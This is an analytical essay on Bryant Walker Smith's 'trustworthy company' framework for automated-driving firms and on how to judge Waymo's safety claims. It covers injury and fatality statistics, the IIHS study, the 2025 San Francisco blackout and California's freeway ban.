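Smith lists his full treatment of the subject, "The Trustworthy Company", as forthcoming in the *Georgetown Law Journal*. In an outline of the same name on his website, a trustworthy company does three things. First, it shares its safety philosophy, explaining what it is doing, why it believes this to be reasonably safe and why the public can believe it. Second, it promises the public that it will market only what it reasonably believes to be safe, be candid about its limitations and failures, and make things right when it fails. Third, it keeps that promise by managing expectations, supervising the product for its whole life and mitigating harm "promptly, fully, and publicly".

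In his November 2019 slides, *The Trustworthy Automated Driving Company*, Smith listed concrete breaches of trust: hyperbolic claims, misrepresented evidence, failure to update technologies, exploitation of the litigation process and forced confidential settlements. He also asked why anyone who can't trust a company when it calls its system "full self driving" should trust it when it calls the system safe. He told the senators that a trustworthy company may still use arbitration, but only if it is voluntary, transparent and open to review, and offers a real remedy.

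Smith has said since at least 2019 that "safety is a marriage, not a wedding", meaning that these duties last a long time. Vehicles stay on the road for decades and can outlast their manufacturers, so a safety case must be a "living document" that the company keeps updating and outsiders keep challenging. Smith worried that the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill before the House of Representatives in early 2026, might require a safety case only when a vehicle was new. He also wanted regulators to hire "hackers" in the broad sense of people who take a system apart and ask whether its conclusions follow from its premises. Hiring them will take money. By his account, NHTSA has roughly as many employees as a single Amazon warehouse, and recent cuts hit its automation team especially hard.

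Smith gave the senators two examples of companies that had been "at best, sloppy" with safety data. In 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, and a Cruise robotaxi then seriously injured her. Cruise quickly showed regulators and some journalists a video of the first impact, but it did not show or mention that its robotaxi had then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later settled with her on undisclosed terms and paid a criminal fine.

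The crash also illustrates the condition about the last vehicle that failed. Smith had assumed that every company would respond by giving its cars a way to sense what was underneath them. But he told the senators that Waymo, whose cars had since killed a cat and a dog, had apparently not done so.

In the Tesla example, a driver relying on the company's driver-assistance system went through a stop sign in 2019 and hit two people, killing one of them. For years Tesla insisted that it did not have key data about the crash. It acknowledged having the data on its servers only after an independent expert recovered them from the car. A jury's verdict against Tesla included $200 million in punitive damages. Smith pointed out that the victims could sue only because they were not Tesla customers and so had not agreed to arbitration.

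### Can trustworthiness be measured, and does it predict crashes?

Some of Smith's criteria are easy to check. Anyone can read a company's arbitration clause or compare its advertising with its owner's manual. But he offers no scale or threshold, so two regulators could examine the same company and disagree about whether confidence in it is "reasonable".

A more serious difficulty is that when a company explains its philosophy and makes its promise before deployment, most of the evidence about whether it will keep the promise is not yet available. In 2019, Smith advised looking for early breaches of trust. Misrepresenting data, for example, gives regulators a strong reason to refuse a company, but finding no breach is weaker evidence that a company can be trusted, because one that has never had a serious crash has not yet faced the temptation that Cruise faced.

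A company could also fake candour. Mihailis Diamantis (2019), a law professor at the University of Iowa who writes about corporate character, discusses this objection under the heading "Aren't Character Traits Easy to Fake?" He also asks whether anyone can distinguish character from other influences on behaviour. For instance, a company may be frank only because a regulator is watching. That motive would matter little while the regulator kept watching, but frankness of this kind would be a poor reason to trust the company with less supervision. Smith's public safety case offers some protection against faking, because outsiders with the data and expertise can check specific claims.

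His two examples don't show whether trustworthiness predicts crashes. In both, the conduct he criticises came after the crash, and in the Tesla case a human was driving. A link is plausible, because a company that examines its failures closely should find dangerous faults sooner than one that hides them. To test this, someone would have to rate companies' trustworthiness before deployment and compare their crash rates later. Smith and Wansley's article focuses on three American robotaxi developers, Waymo, Zoox and Tesla, which are far too few to establish a correlation. When they wrote it in early 2026, only Waymo had a large-scale driverless service.

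## Judging Waymo's safety claims

Smith was advising on how to read companies' safety claims long before Waymo had a large driverless fleet. In May 2015, the Associated Press reported several crashes of automated test vehicles. In *Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Smith (2015) replied that nobody could put the crashes in statistical context without knowing more about them, the conditions in which each company tested, and the situations in which its test drivers took over. He had also been urging developers and regulators to write "break-the-glass" plans for their first high-profile incident, and he suspected that many still had none.

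Smith (2020), in *How Reporters Can Evaluate Automated Driving Announcements*, gave journalists a longer list of questions. He suggested asking whether anyone monitors the car, from inside it or from a remote centre, how often those people intervene, and how many cars each of them watches. Another question was whether a car whose path is blocked waits, asks a human or finds another way. He also suggested asking what the company promised last time and whether it delivered, why it thinks the deployment is reasonably safe, and why anyone should believe it. Smith wanted companies to describe the times a human had to step in as well as the times the car coped, and he thought a company's willingness to do so showed that it was trustworthy. He also wrote that a crash does not by itself make a vehicle unsafe.

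### Waymo's own figures

Waymo now publishes much of what Smith asked for in 2015. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo counts an injury crash whenever someone is reportedly hurt, inside or outside its car, whoever is at fault. Its cars have 0.67 such crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Over the total distance, that is roughly 180 crashes, 82 percent fewer than the 1,020 or so expected at the human rate.

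The human rate comes from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the areas where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. None of Waymo's cities gets much snow. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo scales the human rate up. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74 percent. Waymo also weights the human rate by where its own cars drive, because dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones. It can't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

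The reduction varies by type of crash. Waymo reports 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, against 93 expected at the human rate, and 9 that injured cyclists, against 65 expected. These figures show no sign that the cars protect their passengers at the expense of people outside. The reduction is smallest in rear-end collisions, with 88 injury crashes against 169 expected.

### The insurers' study

IIHS, the insurers' institute, used a different method in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers started with the reports on automated vehicles that companies had to file with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Many were about trivial incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. The researchers removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and incidents under manual control. They read the remaining 736 narratives and asked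 whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 crashes and counted them all. Including the maybes makes the automated cars look less safe.

Driverless Waymos were involved in 64 of those crashes over about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas, again excluding freeways, would have had about 203. The 95 percent confidence interval for the reduction is 60 to 75 percent.

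| Crashes per million miles | Waymo cars | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes, Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Injury crashes, Teoh and colleagues | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |
| All crashes worth reporting to the police, Teoh and colleagues | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% |

The two injury reductions are almost identical, but the rates behind them are very different. Waymo counts every alleged injury, however slight, and compares the total with a human rate that it has adjusted for unreported crashes and for location. A deliberately harsh test compares the rate from Waymo's own count, 0.67, with the institute's lower human rate, 1.49. Waymo's rate is still 55 percent lower. The size of the benefit depends considerably on the benchmark, but Waymo has the lower rate of injury crashes with either of these two.

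The institute's study put Waymo's crash rate in Austin 3 percent above the human rate. We can learn almost nothing from this, because Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles there and had two crashes, compared with 1.9 expected at the human rate. With one fewer crash, its rate would have been 48 percent below the human rate. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and it reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes there.

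The San Francisco result is harder to explain. The institute found only 35 percent fewer crashes there, over 16 million miles. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that inconsistent police reporting might be responsible. Another likely reason is that the institute's crash rate for human drivers covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in San Francisco.

Waymo welcomed the study as confirmation of its own research. The researchers don't work for Waymo, but they relied on it for mileage data and crash narratives, many of which were partly redacted. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and said the federal data were not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

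Other doubts concern which roads the comparison covers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out that Waymo's driverless cars stayed off freeways during the study, although 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' concern that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Both studies leave freeways out of the rate for human drivers too, so the comparison is reasonable for city streets but doesn't show how safe the cars would be elsewhere.

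Robotaxis also drive with nobody inside, which leaves fewer people who could be hurt in a crash. Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymos in the institute's sample, and 25 of those 31 crashes damaged only property, compared with 18 of the 33 involving occupied cars. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed also fell by 82 percent. This is a good answer because empty seats can't explain a similar drop in crashes hard enough to set off an airbag, though they may explain some of the drop in injuries.

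Both studies compare Waymo with the average driver, and Teoh and colleagues wrote that beating that benchmark does not make a deployment "safe". Waymo also tests its system against a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard, but no measured crash rate exists for such drivers, just as none exists for Britain's careful and competent drivers. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes and injuries than the average driver on these streets, but how they compare with a careful driver is still unknown.

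### Has Waymo reduced deaths?

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. The newsletter Understanding AI has described two fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, and there may have been more since. In January 2025 an empty Waymo had stopped at a red light in San Francisco when an SUV hit the traffic behind it at high speed, killing one person and injuring five, according to the newsletter's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. Later that year a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, rear-ended a Waymo and died after another car hit the motorcycle. The newsletter's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* quotes a former Waymo adviser who thought the company "apparently not at fault".

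By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles, just short of RAND's requirement of 275 million, and they have presumably passed it by now. But that requirement applies only if there are no deaths. With two deaths, it rises to about 578 million miles. At the national death rate RAND used, about three people would die over 271 million miles, and a fleet with that same rate would have two or fewer deaths 43 percent of the time.

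The national rate is also a poor match for city streets. A closer rate can be calculated from the figures of Teoh and colleagues, who recorded 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. That is one every 45 million miles, or about six over Waymo's mileage. If Waymo's true total is two, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6 percent of the time, which narrowly misses 95 percent confidence. If the total is three, the chance of a result that low rises to 15 percent. The record is therefore weak evidence of fewer deaths, and a single crash more or less changes its strength. The institute's human rate is also not weighted to the districts where Waymo drives.

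Waymo's most impressive figure is a 95 percent reduction in crashes with serious injury or worse. Waymo had about 3 such crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. By Waymo's definition, the two known fatal crashes are probably among those 3. If so, most of Waymo's serious crashes killed someone, while for human drivers the share is closer to one in ten. The numbers are tiny, but they are a reason not to assume that deaths have also fallen by 95 percent.

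Waymo also has some indirect evidence. It reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results make fewer deaths plausible, though they come from the company's own simulation. They are also consistent with the two known deaths, in which other people drove into the Waymo or the cars behind it.

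### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic signals in part of San Francisco. Waymo's cars stopped in intersections and traffic lanes, and some blocked one another.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith offered some guesses about the cause. The power cut might have taken down the wireless network, leaving the cars unable to reach Waymo's remote staff. The cars and staff might have been able to communicate, but with the cars rejecting every suggestion. Or Waymo might have lacked a good system for sorting and assigning requests once there were more than its staff could handle, in which case delays could have kept growing.

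Waymo's explanation, given three days after the outage, was closest to the last of these. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a human to confirm that it is safe to go. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But so many cars sent requests at about the same time that a backlog built up, and the slow replies added to the congestion.

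In 2020, Smith had asked whether a blocked car waits for a person to intervene. His post took up a related point about the levels of automation. A level 4 car must be able to reach safety without human help. Smith had said earlier in 2025 that a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it simply pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for assistance when a human driver would not.

The problem was also foreseeable. A year earlier, a federal advisory committee on transportation had warned that driverless cars might fail at intersections with dead signals and might stop in hazardous places when a power cut or heavy phone traffic slowed their contact with human advisers. In his written answers to senators in February 2026, Smith credited Waymo with publicly explaining what had happened and how it was responding. Waymo had planned for individual signals to fail but had not considered somewhat wider failures,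 and was now doing so.

But Smith objected to Waymo describing the outage as "widespread" and "an event of this magnitude". The power had failed in one part of one city, where only a couple of thousand automated cars were operating. An earthquake, a mass evacuation or a regional loss of phone service would be far worse, and might come when many more people depend on robotaxis. He told the senators that a credible safety case has to include planning for such emergencies.

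Hardly any of this would appear in a crash rate. Waymo counts crashes in which another vehicle hits one of its stopped cars, but it leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo, because police data omit untouched vehicles too. The comparison would therefore miss a driver who swerves around a stalled robotaxi and hits a cyclist, as well as an ambulance stuck in the resulting traffic jam.

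### School buses and freeways

Smith's post about the blackout also mentioned, without giving details, that Waymo's cars had failed to stop for school buses. Crash statistics would usually miss such failures, because a car that passes a stopped school bus usually hits nobody. But a car could eventually hit a child who is crossing, and it would be better to find the fault before that happens. Andrew Miller wanted regulators to count this kind of illegal but harmless driving.

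In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune). Several of the cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix (Carscoops, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

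The ban doesn't contradict the 82 percent figure, because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate result. Smith's comments on Waymo predate the ban, but by his retrospective test the car was less safe than a human driver when it tried to go around police cars blocking a road. It hit nothing, but few human drivers would have tried this.

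### Is Waymo a trustworthy company?

The first part of Smith's company test is whether a company explains why it thinks its product is reasonably safe. Waymo does this well. It publishes its methods in peer-reviewed journals and lets anyone download the mileage, the list of crashes and the human-driver data behind its percentages. It also published a benchmark for fatal crashes before it had enough miles to use it. In his post on the blackout, Smith called Waymo's academic work "impressive" and said it deserved more recognition.

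Waymo says it judges whether its cars are safe enough before each release, using a safety case that breaks down the possible hazards, sets criteria for accepting them and examines the evidence. The goal is an "absence of unreasonable risk", which is close to Smith's reasonable safety. Waymo then uses crash data to check whether the process worked, and avoids claiming that its crash record proves the cars safe enough. Its public summary describes the process but leaves out the thresholds and test results, so outsiders can check its crash percentages much more thoroughly than its reasons for releasing a particular version of the software.

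The blackout raises a question about that process, since Waymo had a public warning a year in advance and still planned only for isolated signal failures. Waymo points out that an independent audit found its remote assistance in line with industry best practice. The audit is reassuring about everyday operation, but it doesn't show that Waymo has enough staff for a day when hundreds of cars need help at once.

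Smith's verdict on Waymo's candour was mixed. The day after the blackout he wrote that Waymo should be "much more forthcoming" about the traffic jams, the school buses, the two pets its cars had killed and a stowaway they had failed to detect in a trunk. He wanted it to say what had happened and why, what it still didn't know, how it would prevent similar incidents, and when it had actually made the changes. He also wanted its engineers to spend more time talking and listening to local communities. Waymo's explanation two days later met part of this request, as Smith acknowledged in February.

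### Does a long record replace trust?

Smith argued for judging the company because regulators have to predict safety before a system has driven enough miles to measure it. Waymo has now driven enough miles to measure injuries on the city streets where it already operates. Another reason Smith gave, in the press item from Stanford CIS about how companies measure their progress, was that regulators and the public lack the expertise, resources and time to fully understand such complex software. A long record helps with this too, because regulators and the public can count injuries without understanding the code. A regulator deciding whether Waymo should keep driving in Phoenix can rely mainly on its record, if the company reports its crashes and miles honestly.

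New software is harder to judge. Waymo pools data from all its releases, arguing that smaller samples would have less statistical power and that recent miles dominate the total anyway. If an update doubled the injury-crash rate from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles, the older miles would hide much of the increase, and Waymo would still look far safer than human drivers. A regulator would need roughly 13 million miles on the new version to have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the doubling at 95 percent confidence. Over that distance, the cars would have about 18 injury crashes instead of 9. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* estimates that Waymo drove more than 100 million miles in the seven months to mid-March 2026. At that pace, 13 million miles would take about four weeks if the whole fleet had the update. Crash data can therefore reveal a bad update fairly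 quickly, but only after it has hurt people. Before the release, the regulator still depends on Waymo's testing and its honesty about the results.

Waymo's safety record may not carry over to new places either. Waymo argues that its good record builds confidence that its safety process will produce similar results elsewhere, and the process has now worked in several cities, which gives the argument some support. But the freeway incidents also happened under Waymo's process, and Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to Waymo's future locations or to other companies.

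Most of those other companies have no comparable record. The institute found 50 Cruise crashes and 10 Zoox crashes that a person might have reported to the police, but it could not calculate a rate for either company because neither had published the necessary mileage. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. Until that changes, a regulator outside Waymo's territory must rely much more heavily on what a company chooses to disclose.
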